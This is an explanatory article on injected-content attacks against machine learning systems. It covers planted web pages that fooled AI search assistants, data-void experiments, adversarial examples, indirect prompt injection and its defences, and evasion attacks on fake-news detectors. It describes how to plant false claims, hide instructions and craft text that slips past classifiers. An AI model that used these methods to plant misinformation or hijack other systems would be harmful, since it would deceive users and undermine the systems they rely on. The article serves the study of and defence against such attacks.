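# Fake news and other injected content as attacks on machine learning systems

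## What is an injected-content attack?

In an injected-content attack, the attacker adds material, such as a web page, a news story or a batch of comments, to what a machine learning system reads or learns from, so that the system's output changes in the attacker's favour. The attacker does not have to break into the software or alter its code. Classifiers that sort false news from true have always been open to these attacks, which began to affect many more people when chatbots and search engines started to read web pages for users and write their own answers.

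In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, spent twenty minutes writing a page for his personal website as a deliberately silly demonstration, titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". "Every word is a lie," he wrote afterwards in a BBC article quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). The page ranked Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place, followed by some real reporters, who had agreed to appear, and some invented ones. Germain says in Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his site gets little traffic, yet ChatGPT and Google were repeating his ranking as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google's Gemini reproduced the text almost word for word, both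 in its own app and in AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not repeat it.

Germain did it again with a page about made-up traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. His interviewer typed in the question during the recording and got a summary of the page, including the officers' names. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published her own article claiming the hot-dog title, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He guesses that his claim had more support by then, because the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, although the BBC article did so to say it was untrue.

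This is weak evidence, because one reporter asked a few questions and nobody counted how often the false answer came up. The web also held almost nothing else on the subject. But the case illustrates the mechanism well.

### From question to answer

The systems that Germain fooled are retrieval-augmented, meaning that a language model first searches a collection of documents, called the archive, and then answers from the passages it finds. A search assistant's archive is roughly the part of the public web that its search engine has indexed. The archive of a company's internal assistant might be a few thousand files.

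*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps in an AI search. Suppose someone asks which tech journalists can eat the most hot dogs. The system rewrites the question into search queries. A search engine returns candidate pages, and a ranking component scores them for relevance and credibility and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Passages from those pages go into the context, the text given to the model to produce its answer. The model then writes a single answer, usually with links.

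Germain's page entered at the search stage. Once a search engine had indexed it, the page was a candidate for retrieval, and there was almost nothing on the topic to rank above it. The rest of the system then worked as designed, since the model had received a question and a passage that answered it exactly.

He did this without access to the model, its training data, the search index or the ranking rules, and without controlling the user's question. But he did need somebody to ask about the topic, and few people would ask about hot-dog-eating journalists. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could get people to ask. Someone praises an invented supplement, "Ulvexa", in a parents' forum and urges the others to look it up. When a parent then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe, the chatbot has no sign that the question was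 prompted, and the only pages that mention Ulvexa are the attacker's. This makes Ulvexa a data void, a topic on which the web has little or no reliable material.

The trick works on live searches for answers that the training data does not contain, as Futurism explains. Gizmodo's article blurs this point by blaming companies for scraping the web and feeding pages into their models without vetting, which describes training. The difference matters for repair because a search engine can drop or demote a page quickly, whereas a falsehood learned in training stays in the model until someone retrains or replaces it.

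When Gizmodo later asked the question again, Google's summary replied that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed, attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's page and several follow-ups. Gizmodo concluded that the companies had noticed the hoax. It may have been right, and Google later extended its spam rules to the manipulation of AI answers, according to 24 Канал's *AI-чатботы легко обмануть*. But the archive now also held the BBC's account of the hoax, which alone could have changed the answer.

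### The same trick under controlled conditions

Guerra and colleagues tested Germain's anecdote with an experiment. They invented 56 topics in business, health, law, politics and technology, and checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing on them. They then published one harmless page on each topic. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and cited a safety study that does not exist. Finally, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and collected 504 answers.

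The planted page surfaced in 31% of the answers, which nearly always repeated its content and linked to it. The rate depended heavily on the site hosting the page. Pages on brand-new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never surfaced, and excluding them raises the overall rate to 42.3%. For pages on a domain more than six years old, the rate was 78% for Gemini, 52% for Sonar Pro and 38% for ChatGPT. Only 26.8% of the answers that repeated the planted content included a hedge or warning. Asking sceptically made a warning more likely, but the team could not show that it kept the page out of the answer.

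An answer counted toward the 31% as a success for the attacker even if it warned the user about the page. The figure also comes from topics chosen to have little existing coverage, so it doesn't estimate what one page could do on a subject that newspapers and encyclopedias already cover.

Liu and colleagues tested ten AI-search platforms, Chinese and English, by posting articles with distinctive invented phrases on public sites that the platforms already cited often. Eight of the ten cited a made-up concept within seven days. From the day a platform first cited the concept, it cited the planted articles in 62.9% of its answers. For a matter of opinion that people had already discussed at length online, the figure was 18.8%, and only three platforms cited the articles at all. Existing coverage seems to weaken the attack, though the team cautions that the topics also differed in other ways.

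Their results also show that platforms can cite a planted article without repeating its claims. For an invented product, platforms linked to the planted articles in 36.4% of answers after the first citation, but the invented phrases appeared in only 4.7%. An attacker who wants to change what users are told needs the platform to adopt a page's claims, not just read the page or link to it.

Liu and colleagues also posted on a self-hosted WordPress site, but after a week no platform had cited any of it, even with forty posts. This seems at odds with Germain's success, which took one page and a day. The most likely explanation is the standing of the site, as Guerra and colleagues' figures suggest. A search engine may give more weight to a working journalist's home page than to a new WordPress site. This is a guess, since nobody has tested Germain's site against another.

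In experiments on live products, an outsider usually sees the model's answer but not its context. If a planted page doesn't appear in the answer, the outsider usually can't tell whether the search failed to retrieve it or the model received it and left it out. Researchers who build their own archive can tell which happened, and can measure exposure, the share of runs in which the attacker's text reaches the model's context. They can also compare each result with a clean run, in which the same system answers the same question with no injected content. Liu and colleagues came close to a clean run on live platforms by asking all ten about the made-up concept before publishing anything, and none gave a substantive answer.

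### What kind of content

Fake news is false material presented as journalism. Politicians also use the phrase for accurate reporting they dislike, so experiments need narrower terms. A fabricated article is written as a news report but describes an event that did not happen, such as a South Dakota hot-dog championship. A distorted article is a genuine report in which someone has changed one or more facts, for example by turning a company's quarterly profit into a loss. Because most of a distorted article is true, most of it will survive checking.

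Injected content can also be divided into planted claims and planted instructions. A planted claim asserts something false without telling the system what to do. Planted instructions, which security researchers also call indirect prompt injection, are commands to the system. For example, a line buried in a product page might direct any AI assistant to recommend the product. Germain's page and all 56 of Guerra and colleagues' pages were planted claims, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would have found nothing in them.

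Whether a false article counts as an "adversarial example" depends on the definition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broad one from Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper. He defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Under this definition, it matters only that an adversary supplied the input, which need not have any special properties. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly to mean a pixel-level adversarial example, which is an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. The hot-dog page meets only the broad definition.

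Even the broad definition fits a little awkwardly, since a model that faithfully summarises a false page has read the page correctly. The answer is wrong because the page is false, and the mistake belongs to the whole system, which treated one unsupported page as sufficient evidence.

### Where the content gets in

Attackers can place content in four places:

- The item being classified. A site invents a story about a bank failure and words it so that a social network's fake-news detector passes it as genuine.
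- The comments around the item. Some detectors also read the replies under a story, so an attacker who cannot edit the story posts replies that tilt the verdict.
- The archive searched. This is where Germain's page went.
- The training data. Someone spreads a false claim over sites that a developer later collects to train a model, and the finished model repeats the claim without searching for anything. This is data poisoning, which Gilmer and colleagues class as a separate problem from adversarial examples.

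Fake news plays two roles across these entry points, and discussions of the subject often conflate them. In the first, fake news is what a detector has to catch. The system's only task is to judge the article, and the attacker succeeds if a false article passes. In the second, fake news is evidence that misleads a system built for another task. For example, a forecasting program might read the news to estimate whether a merger will go through, without being designed to judge whether the articles are true. The attacker succeeds if a false article changes the estimate.

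The same false article can be used to test a detector or to attack a forecaster, but the results are measured differently. A detector's error rate is calculated by counting the false articles it misses. Measuring the damage to a forecaster requires comparing its answer with the one it would have given without the false article. A detector's good score is therefore little evidence of how a forecaster will respond to a false article, unless the detector filters the forecaster's input.

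### Stating the threat

Whether an attack works depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model is a description of these three things. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that papers on defending against adversarial examples had mostly failed to specify one, and studied abstract games that matched no particular security problem.

The attacker's goal may be targeted, where the attacker wants one specific wrong output, or untargeted, where any error will do. Germain's goal was targeted, since he wanted his own name at the top of the list. Guerra and colleagues set a lower bar, counting an attack as successful if the page appears anywhere among the links. The attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model's internals and training data (whitebox) to none (blackbox), where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Germain was at the blackbox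 end, with the same view of ChatGPT as any other user.

Studies of injected content differ most in what they allow the attacker to do. Germain could publish on a site he owned. Liu and colleagues allowed themselves ordinary accounts on public platforms but ruled out automated tricks to make their posts look popular. They point out that much of the earlier research on poisoning retrieval-augmented systems assumes an attacker who can write documents directly into the archive. That assumption is reasonable for a company wiki that every employee can edit, but for web search it skips the hardest part of the attack. Guerra and colleagues' least visible pages were public the whole time, and none of them reached an answer.

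## How does a false article differ from a pixel change or a hidden instruction?

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from research on pixel-level adversarial examples, and it suits images better than news.

### Two problems on paper

Take an image x, which is a list of pixel values, with the correct label y. A classifier f gets it right, so f(x) = y. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

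f(x + δ) ≠ y, where no pixel changes by more than ε.

Mathematicians write the limit on how much any colour value can change as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and call it a max-norm bound. In an ordinary digital image, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change is one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked the image classifier GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to one such step after the network converts the pixels to its own scale. A value of 120 could change only to 119 or 121. They chose this kind of bound because the file format discards any finer detail, so a classifier should not respond to differences that small.

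Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had posed the problem a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which named adversarial examples, but they posed it the other way round. They chose a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change that would produce it, measuring size by the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich".

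Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter using a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises a value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, so every change increases the total. If there are n values and the weights have an average size of m, the total rises by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 0.007 the total rises by more than a thousand times the average weight size. Neural networks aren't linear, but they behave linearly enough for a one-step version of this attack to work. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25 that still left the digits readable, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

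Now the injected-content problem. Take a question q, an archive D and a system S that searches the archive and answers. The attacker wants a particular answer a*, which S does not give in a clean run, and looks for a set of documents A such that

S(q, D ∪ A) = a*, where A contains at most k documents.

For Germain's hot-dog page, k was 1. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and experimenters have to estimate how often a* comes up over repeated runs.

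The two problems look alike, but ε keeps the attacker's input close to a real one, while k only limits how much the attacker can publish. The second problem has no counterpart to x. The South Dakota championship never happened, so there is no true report of it from which to measure a distance. Measuring the distance to the nearest genuine article, perhaps a story about a real eating contest, would not show whether Germain's page was false. D ∪ A does lie k documents away from D, but nobody compares the two archives, and the web changes by far more than k documents every minute.

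A distorted article does have an original, so it is "grounded" in the sense that Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) use in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers. They call an adversarial example grounded if the attacker made it from a benign sample. Distance from the original is little use here either, because changing "profit" to "loss" alters one word and reverses the report, while a thorough rewrite can replace nearly every word and keep every fact.

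### What the attacker may submit

If distance from an original can't define the attack, something else has to. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by their action space, meaning the inputs they are free to submit, and distinguish five cases:

- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives an input at random and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker again starts from a given input, but may change it visibly if the content survives. Someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers won't mind.
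- Non-suspicious input. The attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
- Content-constrained input. The attacker may submit anything that carries a required payload, as a spam email must carry its advertisement.
- Unconstrained input. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything at all.

A pixel change belongs in the indistinguishable case, although the usual norms for measuring such changes only loosely match what people can see. For example, shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under any of those norms.

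A distorted article fits better as a content-constrained input than as a content-preserving perturbation. It starts from a genuine report, but the attacker changes the content, and the result must contain the false claim. A fabricated article is also a content-constrained input. Both must look unsuspicious if an editor or a trader will read them. A page that only a search assistant will read can be clumsily written, as long as the system retrieves it and uses the claim in its answer.

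Malicious comments can contain any text that shifts the detector's verdict. They are non-suspicious inputs if moderators delete odd-looking comments, and unconstrained inputs if nobody checks. The content-preserving case has an equivalent in news, where a publisher whose false story keeps getting caught rewords it, without changing the story, until a detector misses it.

Gilmer and colleagues proposed these categories to support their criticism of unrealistic threat models. Well over fifty papers on defence had assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only within a norm bound. The team looked for a real product whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Many papers cited an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but such an attacker could instead cover the sign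 with a bag or knock it down. Spammers who hide advertisements in images create those images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images. The best defence then available for handwritten digits failed every time the team changed the background around a digit and left the digit legible. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also worked, typically after about six attempts.

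I find this argument persuasive as a criticism of security claims but less persuasive as a reason to stop the research, which the paper itself gives several reasons to continue.

The early work had no security purpose, but errors that an optimiser finds are still worth removing. A norm bound also saves researchers from labelling each altered picture by hand, because if a change smaller than ε cannot alter what a picture shows, x + δ has the same label as x. Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, had intended the bound as a toy problem whose solutions might carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 they had not.

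Fenaux and Kerschbaum judged in 2024 that the complaint "still partially holds", though by then attack research had begun to move towards less constrained inputs. Theorists still work on the original problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states it in much the same terms as the 2013 paper. Unlike perturbed images, new articles don't come with labels, so somebody has to establish whether each one is true.

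### When the answer ought to change

A picture of a panda still shows a panda after a pixel-level attack, so an image classifier should still label it "panda". A defence succeeds if the classifier's output on the altered picture, f(x + δ), equals its output on the original, f(x).

A system that reads the news can't follow that rule. If a merger collapses and one newspaper reports it, a forecasting program should lower its estimate that the deal will close, based on that article alone. If someone fabricated the article, the program should not change its estimate. The real and fabricated articles could match word for word, so a defence that makes the program less responsive to all new documents will also make it slower to learn what has happened.

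Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, encountered a version of this difference when they tried to adapt adversarial examples from images to text. They used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from the paragraph. They added a final sentence to a paragraph that resembled the question but was about something else. One paragraph said that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a model correctly answered Elway before the sentence was added and Dean afterward.

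A program drafted the sentences, and crowdworkers fixed the grammar and threw out any that contradicted the correct answer. For each of 1,000 questions, the test added whichever remaining sentence lowered the model's score most. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of their errors, the four models studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence.

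People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from counting the worst result from as many as five versions of a question, which gave people several chances to make an ordinary mistake. With one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2, while the four models scored between 39.0 and 46.9.

Jia and Liang call the reading models' weakness overstability, because the models treated different statements as the same. For example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words but describe different people and years. An image classifier that changes its label after an invisible edit has the opposite weakness, oversensitivity, because it treats two versions of the same thing as different.

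Retraining one model on such sentences raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4, but most of that gain disappeared when the pair moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of fake answers. The retrained model then scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it had seen before. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) also found that models trained on these examples learned new shortcuts, and got better results by making the examples more varied.

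The models of 2017 are long obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The added sentences also differ from fake news. They never contradicted the correct answer, so a careful reader could always find it in the paragraph, whereas a fabricated article directly gives a wrong answer to the question.

### The trade-off between ignoring and noticing

Training a system to ignore small changes can make it miss changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that image networks can be too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also miss important ones. They produced pictures with plainly different contents for which a network gave identical probabilities across all 1,000 of its categories. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported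 that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes were more vulnerable to missing important changes than undefended classifiers were.

The explanation comes from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Let O(x) be the label a person would give x, and f(x) the label the model gives. In a sensitivity example, a small change alters f(x) but not O(x). In an invariance example, a small change alters O(x) but not f(x). Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would make people relabel x, and suppose f is trained to keep its answer constant for all changes up to size ε.

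If ε is no larger than ε*, some harmless changes fall outside the protected range and may still fool the classifier. If ε is larger than ε*, the range includes images that show something else, and the classifier mislabels them because it has learned to give the same label throughout the range. Only a distance measure that places every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one would avoid both problems. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

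They tested this on handwritten digits, where changing only 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5. One defence came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They generated 100 altered images within that limit and asked people which digits they saw. The defended model's labels matched the original labels on 96% of the images but matched people's answers on only 63%. On 50 images that one researcher edited by hand, the model's labels matched people's answers 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size don't change the digit.

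The team chose digits because no other vision task had models that could withstand sizeable perturbations, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Applying the result to news is an analogy, though a useful one. The smallest edit that changes a fact is a single word or digit, and a system trained to ignore edits of that size would miss both distorted articles and published corrections. A distance measure that separated true reports from false ones would already be a truth detector. News is also harder for people to check than images, because a person can see that a 3 has become a 5 but often can't tell from the text alone whether a merger has collapsed.

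### Planted instructions

A hidden instruction instead exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with extending prompt injection to material that an application retrieves.

Applications usually divide the model's input with markers. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes the standard layout as an instruction part from a trusted user, followed by a data part from outside. A hidden instruction works when the model follows a line in the data part instead of treating it as data.

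*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the command's structure before inserting the user's text, so the text could never act as a command. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same fix, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

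Defences therefore try to teach or impose the boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The simplest ones add words to the prompt. A "reminder" tells the model not to follow instructions in the data, a "sandwich" repeats the user's request after the data, and "spotlighting" marks the untrusted text; *MINE* (2026) uses all three for comparison. Other defences change the model. One is SecAlign, which *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes and then breaks. SecAlign puts special delimiters at the boundary and trains the model to prefer instructions from the trusted side. In its original tests, it cut the attack success rate to almost zero.

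A third approach limits what a deceived model can do. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), one agent reads untrusted material but has no tool for sending email, and a second agent takes the actions. Of 22,899 attacks, 649 succeeded against a single undefended agent. Splitting the work between two agents reduced that number to 2, and passing the second agent only structured fields, such as sender, subject and summary, reduced it to 0.

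Other studies report much higher success rates for attacks on undefended systems. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), 73.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 41.0% with content filtering, 23.4% once the developers added guardrails to the prompt, and 8.7% with the complete set of defences. *ResumeShield* (2026), on software that screens job applications, reports that all 72 injected cases succeeded against the undefended system and none did once it separated instructions from data. But its simulation assumes that the model never obeys anything in the data region, which largely explains the zero. Undefended success rates of 2.83%, 73.2% and 100% show how much the results depend on the choice of attacks and models, and the defended figures can't sensibly be ranked against one another. Fixed tests may also make a defence look stronger than it is, which is why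 *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* calls for sustained testing by attackers who adapt.

Under perfect separation, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes it, the model could read untrusted content for information, but the content could not change the model's goals, permissions or use of tools. Germain's page would still get through because it contained only information. A reminder to ignore instructions does not help, since the page contains none. Spotlighting marks the page as untrusted, but it marks every honest page in the search results the same way. A model trained with SecAlign treats the page as data, but it still looks for the answer in that data.

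*INFUSE* (2026) tests a defence that rewrites outside text as "neutral, factual information only", to remove anything that sounds like an order. A false championship result written in a neutral tone would survive this defence too, because the rewriter has no way to detect that the championship never took place. In the two-agent design, the reading agent would include Germain's victory in the summary it passes on.

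*Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes between executing injected text as an instruction, processing it as data and ignoring it. Its benchmark treats processing the text as correct and ignoring it as a failure, because a defence can look safe while discarding material that the task needed. That standard is sensible for planted instructions, but a model that faithfully processes a planted false claim also meets it, so a model can score perfectly and still be completely misled.

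Some of this work carries over. An agent with no access to payments can't send money to a fraudster, whether a hidden instruction or a false invoice deceived it. *MINE* includes RAGDefender in its comparisons, a filter from research on poisoned archives that clusters the retrieved passages before they reach the model. The filter compares passages with one another, which doesn't require any of them to contain a command.

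### Mixed cases

Real attacks can combine these methods. A fabricated article might contain a hidden instruction to ignore other sources. A defence that removes the instruction still leaves the article, which the system then has to weigh against the other sources.

An attacker can also construct text much as they would a pixel-level attack. In a second experiment, Jia and Liang used a search program to choose ten words to add to each paragraph, querying the model repeatedly to find the most damaging combination. The result was gibberish, but the average F1 score of four models fell to 6.7. The effect depended heavily on the model under attack. Words chosen to fool one model cut its score to 2.7, while another model scored 48.8 on the same text. The ordinary grammatical sentences transferred between models much better.

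An attacker who knows which retriever a system uses can likewise optimise part of a document so that the search ranks the document highly, and put a readable false claim in the rest. One variant of PoisonedRAG, an attack on question-answering systems, does this. The optimised part may stop working if the developer changes the retriever, but the false claim can still mislead any model that receives it. The table compares the three attacks when they are not combined.

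| | Pixel-level adversarial example | False article | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | A real image with tiny changes | A fabricated or distorted report | Text that gives the system an order |
| Original to compare it with | Always | Only if the article is distorted | Not needed |
| Main limit on the attacker | Size of the change, ε | Number of documents, k, and where the attacker can publish | Access to something the system will read |
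| What goes wrong | The classifier gives a new label to the same picture | The system accepts false evidence | The system obeys text it should only read |
| Correct behaviour | Keep the label | Change the answer for a true report, keep it for a false one | Use the text as data and ignore the order |
| Does separating instructions from data help? | No | No, though limits on tools can reduce the damage | Yes, as far as the separation holds |

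## Can a trained detector catch fake news written to evade it?

A fake-news detector is usually a classifier, a program trained to sort articles into real and fake using thousands of examples that people have labelled. Most detectors rely on features that were more common in the fake examples than in the real ones, and can't check whether an event took place. An attacker who can change those features while keeping the false story can therefore evade them.

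The labeling method also matters. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) trained detectors on 60,235 news articles labeled by outlet. If journalists had rated an outlet as hyperpartisan, every article from it counted as non-credible, even if it was accurate. A detector trained on such data learns how partisan websites write, which is related to falsehood but not the same thing.

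Detectors use four main signals, and an attacker can influence all of them:

- Wording and style. Fake stories in the training data tend to be more emotional or less professional than real ones. The attacker can edit the text or have a language model rewrite it.
- Source. Some web domains are known for hoaxes. The attacker can move to a new domain or imitate a respected outlet.
- Reader comments. People often express doubt under a false story. The attacker can post other comments.
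- Patterns of sharing. Accounts that spread one false story often spread others. The attacker can use accounts with a respectable history.

### Changing the facts and keeping the style

*Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of the first signal. It used Fakebox, a detector that scored an article's title, text and web domain and had a reported accuracy above 95%. The researchers first ran Fakebox on 6,335 unaltered articles, half of them real. It got 52.8% right and was unsure about another 15.4%. It labelled 1,477 of the real articles "biased" and 1,159 "impartial". Words such as "terror", "prison" and "Trump" seemed to count against a story, as did amateurish writing.

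The team then took real articles that Fakebox had accepted and altered them by hand in three ways. Fact distortion changed people, places, actions or other details. In a story about Walmart, replacing the company's name with Apple throughout lowered the score by 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subject-object exchange reversed who did what to whom, so that a story about police shooting a gangster became one about a gangster shooting a policeman. The score did not change, because the article still contained the same words, each the same number of times.

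Cause confounding means inventing a causal link between unrelated events, or cutting a story so that only the convenient parts remain. The team merged an article about Walmart, which had scored 0.7151, with one about local politics in Cleveland, which had scored 0.7652. The combined article scored 0.8585, higher than either original. The paper gives only a few handmade examples against one product and no overall success rate, but these examples show that Fakebox did not check facts.

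Flores and Hao (2022) measured the same weakness in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*. They used BERT, a Google language model that developers often retrain as a classifier, and trained one detector on politicians' statements from the LIAR dataset and another on news articles from the 2016 US election. They then altered the test texts in ways that should have changed the verdict. A script negated sentences, and in a separate test they replaced Democrats' names with Republicans' and vice versa, using only true statements that the swap would make false.

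The election-news detector was 98.8% accurate on ordinary test articles. Negation changed its classification of 0.3% of them, and swapping the politicians changed 4.0%. The LIAR detector's classifications changed more often, 15.5% of the time with negation and 20.0% with the swap, but it was only 57.5% accurate on unaltered text, so some of those changes may be noise. The negation script was crude, and one negated sentence does not necessarily make a long article false. The name swap is better evidence because Flores and Hao picked the statements by hand.

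Flores and Hao also removed intensifying adverbs, such as "totally", from false statements. This should not change the detector's verdict, and it almost never did. But they acknowledge that a detector that rarely reacts to any change will pass this test too. Jia and Liang found the same insensitivity, called overstability, in reading-comprehension models.

### Changing the wording and keeping the facts

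The same kind of detector can also react to edits that don't matter. Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?*, ran ten ready-made attack programs against three detectors. The programs made small edits, such as typos, lookalike characters and near-synonyms, and the team concluded that software could automatically get false statements past the detectors. But each research group used its own data, detectors and attacks, so nobody could compare results across groups.

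Przybyła and colleagues built a benchmark, BODEGA, to fix that. It covers four tasks: spotting articles from hyperpartisan outlets, spotting sentences that use propaganda techniques, checking claims against Wikipedia passages, and spotting Twitter threads that began as rumours. They ran eight attack programs against four classifiers. Most of the programs repeatedly edit the text, check the classifier's score and keep the edits that help.

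In one case the classifier labeled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.8% confidence. The attack program tried 26 versions of the sentence. Replacing "Despite" with "Given" changed the label to "not propaganda", with 54.7% confidence.

A successful attack has to change the verdict without ruining the text, so BODEGA scores each attempt as

score = C × M × L,

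where C is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it did not, M is the similarity in meaning between the old and new texts, and L is their similarity character by character. M and L run from 0 to 1. A perfect attack would score 1, and an attack that replaces the article with something else scores close to 0 even if it fools the classifier.

On hyperpartisan news, the best attack changed an average of 90% of verdicts across the four classifiers, and the altered articles had a character similarity of 0.97 to the originals. Rumour threads were the hardest target. The best attack there changed 62% of verdicts and distorted the meaning more, perhaps because a thread contains many posts that each carry some evidence.

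The table gives the score of the best attack when success meant getting the classifier to accept non-credible text as credible. Higher numbers mean a more vulnerable classifier. BiLSTM is a small neural network trained from scratch, and the Gemma models are Google language models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
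| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Przybyła and colleagues found that the large models were often easier to fool than BERT, although they were usually more accurate. In fact checking, the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. They suggest that smaller models may be the better choice where attacks are likely.

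The results don't support that advice for every task. On hyperpartisan news, the task closest to ordinary fake-news detection, Gemma 7B was by far the hardest classifier to fool. The best attack needed about 2,300 tries per article against it, compared with about 750 against BERT. If any changed verdict counts as a success, Gemma 7B also did better than BERT on propaganda, scoring 0.44 to BERT's 0.50 (lower is better). It is safer to conclude that a larger model doesn't reliably make a detector more robust.

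The attacks look stronger than they would be in practice, partly because some of them succeeded by changing what the text meant. The team read the 20 highest-scoring examples for each task from one strong attack on the weakest classifier. In 17.5% of these examples, including 8 of the 20 rumours, the text had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply.

The attacker could also query the classifier without limit and see its numerical score each time. The best attack on hyperpartisan news used 910 queries per article, and a social network would probably notice an account that posted 910 versions of the same story. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems* (Batool, Canino and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids these repeated queries to the platform. The attacker trains a substitute detector, tests edits on it in private and submits only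 the finished text to the platform. This works only if a text that fools the substitute also fools the platform's detector.

### Leaving the article alone

Someone who wants to protect or discredit another person's story can't edit it, but can post comments under it. In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) studied this attack by training a text generator to write short comments that resembled real ones, stayed on the article's topic and pushed a detector towards a chosen verdict. For an article about why Hollywood no longer cast Renée Zellweger, the generator wrote "why do we need to ruin this season", which neither supports nor disputes anything in the article.

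The team tested the comments on celebrity stories from the fact-checking site GossipCop and on rumours about breaking news from a dataset called PHEME. They developed the comments against one detector, then used them on five others whose internals the generator had never accessed. Those five labelled the articles real about 90% of the time. When the team could develop the comments against the target detector itself, the attack worked about as well at getting true stories labelled fake as at getting fake stories labelled real.

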